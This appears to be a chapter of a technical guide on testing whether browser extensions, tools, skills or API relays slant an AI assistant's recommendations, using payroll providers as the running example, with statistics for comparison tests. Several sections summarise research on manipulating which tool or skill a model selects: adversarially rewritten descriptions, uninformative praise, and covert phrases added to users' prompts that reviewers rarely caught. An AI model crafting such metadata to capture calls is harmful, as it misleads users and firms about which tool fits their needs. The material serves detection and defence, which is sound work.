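To measure how much answers vary, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026, *Ask Again*) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times from each of Germany and the United States. They collected 60,000 answers within four days in July 2026 and compared the items each answer listed, such as products or places. Two answers to the same question listed a different item first 32% of the time. The average RBO between repeats (p = 0.7) was 0.69 overall and 0.73 for ChatGPT. A single payroll list with an RBO of 0.79 would therefore be unremarkable.

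The pages an assistant cites can vary even more than the items in its answer. When Chen and Koudas asked the GPT model the same question twice in one day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. The model had written almost entirely new search queries the second time. Selvam and Ghosh removed this source of variation by replaying identical saved conversations, and the model still changed 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page.

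Other causes work more slowly or affect only some questions. In Chen and Koudas's 90 days of data, the pages that ChatGPT cited changed steadily from one fortnight to the next. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that changing the country made little difference on average but lowered RBO by more than 0.10 for about one question in six on at least one assistant. They used no accounts, so their results don't show how much personalisation adds.

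A model may also have its own bias toward certain brands. Chen and Koudas gave the GPT model product descriptions under randomly assigned brand names and told it that the names meant nothing. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A payroll company may therefore always come first because of the model's own bias.

To measure all this for the office worker's extension, the tester asks the same question many times with the extension and many times without it. The runs should alternate on the same day, from the same place and with equivalent accounts, so that a new page in the index affects both groups. The tester then calculates the average RBO among the runs with the extension, among those without it, and between the two groups. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a formula for comparing assistants that works here too:

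extra change = average of the two within-group scores − between-group score

If the within-group scores are 0.70 and 0.72 and the between-group score is 0.58, the extra change is 0.13. A result near zero would mean adding the extension changes the list no more than asking again does. For comparison, switching from one assistant to another gave an average of 0.18.

The number of runs needed depends on how close the competition is. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs were almost always enough to identify the item that most often came first when it led by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was ten points or less, eight runs identified it about half the time and 25 runs about 60% of the time. In a close contest, it makes more sense to report how often each company came first than to name a winner. A significance test can assess whether a difference is larger than chance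 would produce.

Tool B is harder to test this way, because removing it also removes the search. Another search tool would have a different index and could return different pages without any manipulation. The tester can at least bypass the model and send tool B the same search terms each time, so that the queries don't vary. People who don't know which companies pay tool B's maker can then rate how relevant each page is. If paying companies' pages consistently rank above equally relevant pages from other sources, that is evidence of a slant, although the ranking might reflect legitimate factors that the raters can't see, such as the date of a page's last update.

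The firm can then test whether the order changed the recommendation the office worker received. As Selvam and Ghosh did, the tester takes the saved conversation, puts tool B's results in the order the raters preferred, and has the model write the final answer again several times. The tester then does the same with the results in their original order. If both versions recommend the same payroll providers equally often, tool B's ranking may still be slanted, but there is no sign that it changed the recommendation.

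## Checking which tool the assistant chooses

Tool B can slant a list of payroll providers only if the model calls it. Its maker earns money on each search, so the maker also has a reason to divert calls from tools A and C to B, even if B's results are fair. To find out whether B gets calls through manipulation, a tester first has to know how many it would get without manipulation.

### How a model picks a tool

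The model receives every tool's metadata along with the user's question. If there are thousands of tools, a search program first shortlists those whose descriptions most resemble the request, as *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains. The model matches the request to the metadata and writes a call, which is structured text containing one tool's name and its arguments (the values for its parameters). For the office worker's question, the arguments might be the search terms "payroll provider 40 employees".

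The model chooses between tools by comparing text that their makers wrote, without seeing the tools' code or trying them out first. A tool can therefore be chosen over a better one because its description happens to be closer to the way people phrase their requests. This doesn't break any platform's rules.

Even a parameter's name can determine which tool a model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP*, gave five models pairs of email tools that differed in one parameter name. When one tool called the recipient `to` and the other called it `recipient_id`, the models chose the second tool in only 1–10% of trials. When the second tool used `receiver` instead, they chose it in 35–51% of trials. This is probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal code, whereas the requests gave an email address. A tool maker could therefore get far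 more calls by renaming this parameter, without adding any praise to the tool's description.

The order in which the client lists the tools also affects which one the assistant chooses. When Li and colleagues offered two order-placing tools that differed only in name, all five models picked the first one in 92–100% of trials. If the firm's chat page always lists B first, that position may account for much of how often B is chosen.

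### Total-variation distance

A tester needs a way to say how far selection shares have moved. Suppose a test gives these shares under two conditions:

| Tool | First condition | Second condition | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| A | 35% | 28% | −7 |
| C | 25% | 17% | −8 |

Total-variation distance is half the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × (0.15 + 0.07 + 0.08) = 0.15

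The formula halves the sum because every call that B gains is one that A or C loses. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two conditions have no chosen tool in common. Here, at least 15% of the calls would have to go to a different tool to turn one set of shares into the other.

The distance doesn't show which tool gained, so the tester should also report the change in B's share. The distance is also never negative, so random variation alone raises its average above zero. With 100 requests in each condition and no real change, the average distance for these shares would still be about 0.08. A test therefore needs enough requests to distinguish a distance of 0.15 from chance.

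### How uneven the choice is without manipulation

Equal shares of use among similar tools are the wrong baseline for checking whether an assistant's choices have been manipulated. Blankenstein and colleagues took ten groups of five tools from RapidAPI, a large marketplace, with each group doing a single job such as weather forecasting or translation. For each group, they generated 100 requests that all five tools could answer, and removed by hand any that favoured one provider. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

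If a model had no preference, each tool would get 20% of the calls. For the seven models tested, the average distance from this even split ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The distance from an even split between positions in the list, regardless of which tool was there, ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek. Models tended to rely on position when no tool stood out. Among the tools that convert addresses to map coordinates, some received ten times as many calls as others.

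The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description resembled the requests in meaning. But this similarity, length, readability and other features together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices. The analysis covered only 50 tools, so it may have missed weaker patterns. A tester has to measure B's fair share because it can't be worked out from B's description.

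Asking a second model isn't a good substitute, because most of the larger models favoured the same tools. The baseline also depends on the set-up. Rewording the system prompt moved calls from one tool to another, and removing some tools from the list could make the choice either more or less even. One early batch of DeepSeek results varied strangely because the provider had updated the model between runs without notice. A tester should therefore keep the system prompt and tool list fixed, record the model's version, and alternate the two conditions rather than run them a week apart.

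### Which metadata matter

Blankenstein and colleagues then altered the metadata to see what the models relied on. Replacing the description of each group's most popular tool with random text moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's shares by an average distance of 0.42. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by 0.34. Across the various edits, the average was 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for Gemini. For both models, changing names had less effect than changing descriptions.

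Results for individual groups varied widely around these averages. In one group, swapping the two descriptions reversed the tools' popularity, while in another it changed almost nothing. Scrambling every description and parameter explanation in a group made the choices more uneven, so a tester can't create a neutral baseline by deleting the descriptions or replacing them with nonsense.

Li and colleagues tested newer models in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. For each of five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, they wrote tools that differed in only one part of their metadata. They based these tools on a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, in which 169 tools called `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. Each model received 50 requests per task, with two, three or five tools to choose from,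 and every tool appeared equally often in each position.

The researchers used a conditional logit model to separate the effect of an edit from that of position. The model gives each tool a score with two parts, one for its version of the metadata and one for its place in the list, and finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. A tool with a higher score than its rivals is more likely to be selected. A tool that was chosen only because it came first would get a high score for position and none for its description.

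To express the effects as shares of calls, suppose one of three tools has the favoured version and position makes no difference. An effect of 0 would give that tool a third of the calls. An effect of 1.48, the median for server names among the clear results, would give it 69%, and an effect of 3.82, the median for parameters, would give it 96%.

The table shows the results with three tools. An effect counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The favoured version is the fuller one for descriptions, and the one more common among real tools for the other parts.

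| Part changed | Example of the two versions | Clear effects | Clear effects for the favoured version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 19 of 29 | 17 |
| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 6 of 29 | 6 |
| Description | With or without an explanation of the parameters | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| Parameters | Separate fields or one combined field | 23 of 28 | 22 |

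In two further parameter tests, the model chose the favoured version every time, which is too one-sided for the method to estimate.

Li and colleagues found a strong effect when they changed the parameters' names and structure. Blankenstein and colleagues found that changing parameters mattered least, but they scrambled only the explanations of the parameters. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a tester who examines only descriptions could miss the main reason for B's success.

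A fuller description doesn't always help. In the email task, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek called a tool more often if its description explained the parameters, when most of the rival tools had brief descriptions. When most rivals explained theirs too, this advantage disappeared, and Gemini chose the brief version more often. B's advantage may therefore shrink if A's and C's makers improve their descriptions, so the tester has to use the list of tools that the firm actually offers.

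The models were much harder to sway when only one tool could do the job. Li and colleagues added an optional field for copying in a second person to one of two otherwise equivalent email tools. When the request required copying someone in, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The experiments used short, generated requests in English and never ran the tools, so results may differ in longer conversations.

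### How much deliberate rewriting can gain

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tool's maker could raise its selection share. They used the same ten groups of tools. A language model rewrote one tool's name and description, received the new selection share, and tried again, up to ten times. It could not change the tool's parameters. The researchers shuffled the order of the tools to limit the effect of position.

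They then tried a defence in which the assistant's model reworded every tool description in an objective style before the assistant chose a tool. The last column gives the results when the rewriting model could practise against this defence.

| Model | Original text | Rewritten | Rewritten, with neutral rewording | Rewritten to beat neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
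| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 34% |

The shares for rewritten text somewhat overstate the attack's success because they come from the best round for each tool, but a maker who tests different wordings would also keep the best one. Most of the gain came within two rounds. The method reached a share of around 60% without access to users' requests or competing tools, compared with around 80% with access to both.

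Text written to influence one model often worked on another, though the result depended mostly on the model choosing the tool. DeepSeek picked the rewritten tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the text. Gemini and Llama typically picked it 20–40% of the time. A tool's maker therefore doesn't need to know which model the office worker's firm rents.

Neutral rewording removed about half of the gain for DeepSeek but less than a fifth for GPT-OSS. It worked much better in a separate test where the researchers added a fixed boast to descriptions, cutting the tool's share from 89% to 23% for Grok. The difference may be partly because the rewriting model put its bias into statements that looked factual, which an objective paraphrase would keep. The rewording also left the edited names in place. A tester who neutralises only the descriptions may therefore underestimate how much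 B gains from its metadata.

Sneh and colleagues also tried to detect the rewritten descriptions by how predictable their wording was, but this failed because ordinary descriptions were about equally predictable. The rewritten ones were usually much longer. Length might help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it isn't evidence of manipulation.

### Choosing between skills

Skills raise the same problem, since the assistant sees only their names and descriptions until one matches a task. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler method that changes both the skill's description and a ready-made prompt of the kind people copy from online collections. Both texts cover the same subject, so the skill looks like an especially good match, but neither tells the model which skill to choose.

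The researchers picked eight skills to promote and gave each six competitors, so a random choice would select the promoted skill 14% of the time. Altering both texts raised the promoted skills' average share of selections from 15.2% to 63.5%. All eight models chose the promoted skills more often, with gains of 11.5 to 69.6 percentage points, even though the researchers used the same texts for every model.

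Changing only the description raised the share from 15.4% to 27.4%. This smaller gain is the better guide for the office worker, because she types her own questions. The larger gain would be relevant if an extension or a relay, both of which can edit prompts, added matching phrases to hers. The researchers don't test such edits.

Reading the texts is unlikely to expose this method. Seven technically experienced reviewers saw each prompt with its description, without knowing which pairs the researchers had altered. They would have blocked only 2.9% of the altered pairs, compared with 91.4% of pairs that openly told the model what to choose. They were still a little suspicious of the altered pairs, approving 69% outright compared with 89% of the originals. Two automatic filters blocked about a quarter of the altered inputs, but also 27% and 38% of the unaltered ones.

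Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms rewrite every skill's description in a standard form, based on its full documentation. They didn't test this. Rewriting might work less well here than it did against boasts in the ToolTweak experiments, because the added phrases describe things the skill can really do.

### The neutral-description check

The tester can measure the effect of B's wording by giving the model the same tools under neutral names and descriptions. The firm can do this in a copy of its chat page that translates the neutral names back to the real ones when it runs a tool call.

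1. Fix a set of requests that A, B and C can all handle, and that don't mention any tool by name.
2. Shuffle the order of the tools so that each appears equally often in every position.
3. Run the requests with the original metadata, and again with neutral names and descriptions for all three tools.
4. Compare the selection shares, counting requests for which the model called no tool as a separate outcome.
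5. Compare the arguments in the calls as well as the names of the tools.

Real questions from the firm's logs are the best source of requests, because small differences in phrasing can change which tool the assistant chooses. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Qwen preferred tools with separate fields for a software project's owner and name when the request gave them separately, but the tool with a single field when the request gave them as a single path.

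For the second step, the three orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are enough, so each request runs three times under each condition. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rotating the list this way gave much the same shares as fully random orders.

Writing the neutral text takes the most care. Someone who doesn't know which tool is under suspicion should describe all three in the same format and at similar length, covering what each tool does, what it needs and what its limits are. They should remove praise, comparisons with rivals and instructions to the model, but keep real differences. If someone has confirmed that B covers more payroll providers than A, the neutral description should include that. Otherwise the test would treat useful information as manipulation.

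The neutral names shouldn't contain numbers. Sneh and colleagues found that an assistant chose two identical tools at very different rates when their names ended in "1" and "2", perhaps because the numbers look like a ranking. Random letters are safer, and the tester can reassign them between runs. The first comparison leaves the parameters unchanged, because changing them along with the names would mix two effects. A second comparison can give all three tools the same parameter names if the chat page can translate them.

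Suppose the shares in the earlier table came from this check, with neutral text in the first condition and the original text in the second. B's baseline is its 40% share under neutral text. That share is above a third, perhaps because of B's parameters or real features, but not because of its wording or position. The original names and descriptions add 15 percentage points.

The tester restores B's original name alone, then its description alone, and then the description one sentence at a time to find out which words are responsible. If the name accounts for most of the gain, the cause may be text about the brand in the model's training data. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on text about one tool, and the tool's share of selections rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A well-known tool can therefore have an advantage that doesn't come from its maker editing the metadata.

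The tester can also check which rival lost the calls. If B's text only made B more attractive, A and C would lose calls roughly in proportion to their earlier shares, which here means about 9 percentage points for A and 6 for C. The actual losses of 7 and 8 points are close enough that chance could explain the difference in a small test. If C had lost nearly all its calls and A none, the tester should look in B's description for a sentence about C. Uneven losses are only a clue, since Blankenstein and colleagues saw them even when they had merely swapped two descriptions.

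The arguments matter because a description can change them without changing which tool the model calls. For example, B's description might tell the model to search for "certified partners", while B's share of calls stays at 40%. That description could also affect the search terms the model sends to A or C, because the model reads all the metadata together. Search terms vary from run to run, so the tester should count how often a suspicious term or company name appears under each condition, and how often a requirement such as "40 employees" is missing.

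The original metadata in the test must be the text the model received when it made the suspicious choices. If the tool's definition has changed since the firm approved it, testing the approved copy could give a clean result even though the tool is now manipulating the choice.

### Good documentation or manipulation

A 15-point gain shows that B's wording attracts calls, but clear documentation attracts them too. In experiments by Li and colleagues, explanations of parameters attracted calls, and the makers can point out that these explanations can also help a model fill the parameters in correctly. Wang and colleagues accept that harmless wording can change a ranking by making real differences between skills clearer. If a firm penalised every gain, makers would have a reason to keep their descriptions vague. Testing several wordings and keeping the most successful one is also ordinary commercial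 practice.

However, praise that carries no information makes models more likely to choose a tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) gave two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, pairs of tools and added uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", to one tool in each pair. Four kinds of praise together raised that tool's share of selections by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A single superlative raised it about as much as a verifiable specification did.

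This seems to conflict with Blankenstein and colleagues, who found little connection between promotional words and tool selection. But they compared real tools that differed in many ways at once, which could hide the effect of praise, whereas Haochuan Wang changed only the praise.

Praise can also lead the assistant to choose a tool that can't do the job. When one tool's numerical limit was too small for the request, nano chose that tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% of the time with praise. In one case, the request involved a 300 MB file, and the praised tool accepted only 5 MB. Praise never led either model to choose a tool for the wrong region or language. These results are provisional because independent ratings of the phrases are incomplete and because the researcher decided to separate numerical limits from other limits only after collecting the data.

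The tester may be able to tell documentation from advertising by adding requests that B handles badly, such as a comparison of 15 payroll providers when B returns only five results. Good documentation should lead the model to choose B more often for requests that suit it and less often for those that don't. If the original text makes the model choose B more often for both, it is drawing the model towards B regardless of the user's needs. Requests that B can't serve because of region or language would work poorly for this test, since models seem to notice those mismatches despite the praise.

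Text that fails this test is bad for users, but if it is truthful and public, it is salesmanship rather than covert manipulation. The paired texts in the skill study are harder to classify. A truthful description full of relevant detail is documentation, even if its maker chose the details to get the assistant to call the skill more often. But if the maker also adds matching phrases to users' prompts without telling them, the combination is manipulation, even though each text looks harmless alone.

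A firm that controls its own client can make the distinction matter less by keeping the neutral descriptions after the test and shuffling the tools for every request. In Haochuan Wang's study, putting numerical limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, while a general warning in the system prompt affected only one model.

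Blankenstein and colleagues use a small model to remove the tools that can't do the job, then choose at random among the rest. For GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the average of the tool and position distances from 0.38 to 0.09. The small model almost never kept an unsuitable tool, but it dropped about 11% of the suitable ones. Choosing at random gives toolmakers less reason to polish their descriptions, but it also sends as many calls to a slow or expensive tool as to a good one. The small model still relies on those descriptions, so a tool that falsely claims to do the job could still be chosen.

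## Designing a comparison test

There are several ways the office worker's extension could steer her towards the company that pays its maker, and a tester may not think of all of them. A comparison test avoids this problem because it measures only the outcome. The tester asks the assistant the same questions with and without the extension, and counts how often the paying company comes first. A difference between the two counts could come from the extension, from chance, or from anything else that changed between the runs, so most of the design work goes into ruling out the other causes.

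The test is needed only for effects that leave no original to check against, such as a slant in what a remote server returns.

### Decisions before the first run

The tester first writes down the suspected effect, for example that answers about payroll name the paying company first more often when the extension is on. The tester then measures the share of displayed answers that name that company first. Without a written prediction, the tester could easily look through 20 companies afterwards and report the one whose share happened to change.

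The tester also decides how small a change is worth acting on. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning a study around the smallest difference that would matter. It advises using a pilot to learn how much results vary, but not to estimate the effect. The firm might set its threshold at a rise of ten percentage points. The note should also fix the number of runs, the statistical test and how to handle refusals and failed requests.

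A tester who doesn't yet know what to suspect can explore first, as long as the real test uses new questions. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to measure how further training changes a model's behaviour. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour and found the clearest changes in two. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results. The overall score across all seven hadn't moved, so a tester who measures only the general quality of answers could miss a manipulation that favours one company.

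### Running the same questions in both arms

A run is one question asked once, and all the runs under one condition form an arm. For an extension, the clean reference is a copy of the browser profile without the extension. Each run starts a new conversation, and both profiles have the same saved memories and account settings. For a relay, the clean reference is the model provider's own service.

As in the ranking check, the tester should alternate between the two arms so that a model update affects both. The tester groups the runs in pairs, one from each arm, and tosses a coin to decide which run in each pair goes first. An update may not change the model's name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If the provider offers a dated version of the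 model, the tester should use it.

The account type, location and model settings also have to match. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a relay serving the right model could fail their test because of a change in settings.

Some assistants let the user turn step-by-step reasoning on or off, and reasoning can hide an effect that appears without it. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. If the firm's staff use both modes, the tester should test both.

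Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, makes its answers vary less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test. The results would then not describe the assistant as the firm uses it.

People who score the answers shouldn't know which arm each came from. The tester removes anything that identifies the extension, such as its logo, and shuffles the answers. If a language model does the scoring, the same version should score both arms. Kaplan argues that the scoring model's biases then largely cancel out, unless it can't detect that kind of change at all. Most of the noise in Kaplan's results came from the tested model rather than the scoring model, so adding questions improved precision more than a better scorer would have.

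### Clean runs and seeded manipulations

Before trusting a difference between the arms, the tester needs to know how large a difference arises when nothing has changed. Kaplan's null test measures this by comparing two sets of clean runs as if one had used the extension. If they differ by eight points, a ten-point difference in the real test is weak evidence that the extension changed the outputs. Repeating the null test also measures the false alarm rate. At the usual 5% threshold, about one clean comparison in 20 should raise an alarm. If five in 20 do, something is wrong with the set-up, such as a cache that returns the same saved answer to several runs.

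The tester can measure the detection rate by seeding known manipulations. They could write a small extension that puts the paying company first in a known share of answers, then send its runs through the whole process, including the blind scoring. This can also expose mistakes that no formula would predict. The scoring program might be reading the stored answer instead of the screen, or a scorer might overlook a recommendation that doesn't use the company's full name.

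The seeded manipulations should vary in strength and be as subtle as the suspected one, because obvious ones would make the test look better than it is. The tester also needs enough of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the test catches 16 of 20, its measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

A tester can save a batch of clean answers and a batch of altered ones, then have a computer draw thousands of simulated tests from them in different proportions. This takes fewer resources than running twenty full tests.

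### Choosing the statistical test

A statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the component had no effect. By convention, testers treat a p-value below 5% as statistically significant.

Fisher's exact test is suited to comparing proportions. Suppose the paying company comes first in 87 of 290 runs with the extension and in 58 of 290 without it. The test calculates how often randomly distributing the 145 first places among all 580 runs would produce a split at least this uneven, which is about 0.7% of the time. The test also works when the counts are small.

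Comparing rankings requires a permutation test, because there is no simple formula for how much a score such as rank-biased overlap varies by chance. The tester calculates the extra change between the arms, which was 0.13 in the earlier example, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the runs, recalculating it each time. If ten of 1,000 shuffles give 0.13 or more, the p-value is about 1%. When the test covers several questions, the tester shuffles labels only among runs of the same question. The method is valid because coin tosses assigned the labels, so they are interchangeable if the extension does nothing. With three runs in each arm, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two arms gives the same score, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%.

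*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for whole texts that checks whether a service is running the model it advertises. The test compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as a compressed model or a hidden watermark. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024.

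This kind of test detects changes in wording, whoever benefits from them. It would always flag the office worker's summariser, which is meant to shorten answers. It is better suited for a relay, or for an extension that has no reason to alter the answers.

Miao and colleagues' method is cheaper. They ask five simple questions, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each, and compare how often each option comes up. They combine the five p-values so that one strong result counts even if there is no difference on the other questions. For the four models whose costs they analysed, a test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But they tested whether a relay had swapped the whole model. A relay that only promotes one payroll provider would pass, because none of the questions gives it an opportunity to do so.

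### The number of runs

For two shares, p₁ without the component and p₂ with it, Naqvi and colleagues give a formula for the runs needed in each arm. At 5% significance and an 80% detection rate, it is:

runs per arm = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the detection rate. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290.

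| Share without the extension | Share with it | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 20% | 30% | About 290 |
| 20% | 25% | About 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | About 6,500 |

These figures are approximate. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 294 runs for the second row, and Fisher's exact test requires about 310 because it is more conservative.

With only 100 runs per arm, the test would miss a real rise from 20% to 30% more than 60% of the time. When it did detect the rise, it would overstate it, because only an observed difference of about 12 points or more would be significant.

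The 80% target is a convention from behavioural research. Naqvi and colleagues explain that using it means treating a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss. A firm that worries more about missing a manipulation could aim for 90%, which takes about 390 runs per arm to detect the same ten-point rise.

Testing questions that an extension is likely to target can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the extension acts only on questions about payroll, where it raises the share of answers recommending its paying sponsor from 20% to 40%. If one test question in ten is about payroll, the overall share rises only to 22%, and the tester needs 6,500 runs per arm to detect the change. If every question is about payroll, 80 runs per arm are enough.

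Kaur (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a test produces harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one clean result is about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 clean results from a test with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

### Repeated answers to one question

If the tester asked one question 290 times in each arm, the result would be precise but would apply only to that question. The extension might promote the paying company to a firm of 40 people but not to a firm of 400. To learn about payroll questions in general, the tester needs many different ones. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so each repeat adds less information than a new question.

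The design effect expresses this as a multiplier for the number of runs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). With ten answers per question and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the number of runs needed rises from 290 to about 550.

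The correlation can be much higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated ratings by language models and found that ten ratings of one item gave only as much information as one or two independent ratings. Treating them as ten independent ratings made the standard error, a common measure of uncertainty, about 2.7 times too small. More repeats hardly help, because under this formula they never give more information than 1/ρ independent answers.

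The design effect applies in full when each arm gets different questions. Asking both arms the same questions removes part of it, because a question on which the paying company always comes first adds equally to both shares and cancels out in the difference. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference between the arms for each question and averaging those differences. In one of his examples, this reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third.

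The effect can still vary between questions, so the tester should treat each question as one observation. A common way to do this is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws whole questions at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test. It does this thousands of times and records how much the average difference between arms varies. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that this method understates the uncertainty when there are few groups, which here are the questions. Sixty questions asked five times each are therefore better than ten asked 30 times each, although both make 300 runs. Fisher's exact test treats all runs as independent, so it fits best when each question appears once in each arm.

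### Several comparisons at once

A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if no component is manipulating outputs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two standard corrections for this and applies them to every comparison made, so a user can't correct only the ones worth reporting.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. For 20 comparisons, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 5% ÷ 20, the next below 5% ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged results at 5%, or whatever level the tester chooses. Holm's method is better before accusing a particular maker, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening of many components.

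Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the detection rate unless the tester adds runs. With ten comparisons, the strictest significance threshold is 0.5%, and detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at that level takes about 490 runs per arm instead of 290. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids the need for these extra runs.

### The test of 20 relays

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues used many of these methods to check whether relays' answers were as good as those from the official services. They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The sample wasn't random, and it excluded relays that required cryptocurrency or had no English interface.

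The researchers began with 96 candidate questions about recent events, specialised knowledge and difficult tasks. They put each question three times to both official models and to three cheaper models that a dishonest relay might use instead. For each official model, they kept the questions that it usually got right and that at least two of the cheaper models usually got wrong. This left 25 questions per official model, which they finalised before testing the relays.

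Each relay received every question five times, giving up to 125 scored answers per model. The official service received the same questions, usually on the same day. When an answer needed human judgement, two of the researchers scored it without knowing which service had produced it. In the first batch, they agreed on 245 of 252 items.

One study compared the share of correct answers through each relay with the share through the official service, using Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The study flagged a relay if the corrected p-value was below 5%, or if it was below 15% and the difference was at least 20 percentage points. The largest differences were hard to explain by chance. Through one relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official service.

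The test flagged seven of the ten low-price relays and two of the other ten. If nine flags were assigned at random among the 20 relays, one group or the other would get at least seven about 7% of the time. The researchers therefore reported a p-value of 0.07, which missed their 5% threshold, so they couldn't conclude that low-price relays are worse. They then added a stricter way of counting flags, which gave a p-value of 0.02, but they warn readers not to treat this later result as stronger evidence.

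Something other than a cheaper model could explain two of the flags. One disappeared when the researchers excluded refusals instead of counting them as wrong answers. The other belonged to a relay whose replies suggested that it had given the model a coding assistant's instructions.

The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine had a flag in both rounds, 19 had none in either, five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five lost flags had come from differences of less than nine points, so those differences may only have drifted across the threshold. One relay that charged the official price went from no deficit to a deficit of 25 points. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. That would fit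 a relay that sent part of its traffic to an older model.

The study had no full null test, in which the official service is retested as if it were another relay, so it isn't clear how many of the seven changes would have happened anyway. The official models' scores varied by up to four points between batches.

The flags also come from Fisher's test, which treats repeated answers to the same 25 questions as independent. For the three combinations flagged in the first batch, the researchers checked the effect of this assumption with a bootstrap that resampled whole questions, and all three differences remained above zero. They didn't run this check on the later flags.

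### What the simulations could detect

To estimate their test's detection rate, Wu and colleagues mixed saved answers from the official models with saved answers from the cheaper ones. They simulated 1,000 tests for each mixture. The table shows how often the test raised a flag.

| Official model | Replacement | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
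| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |

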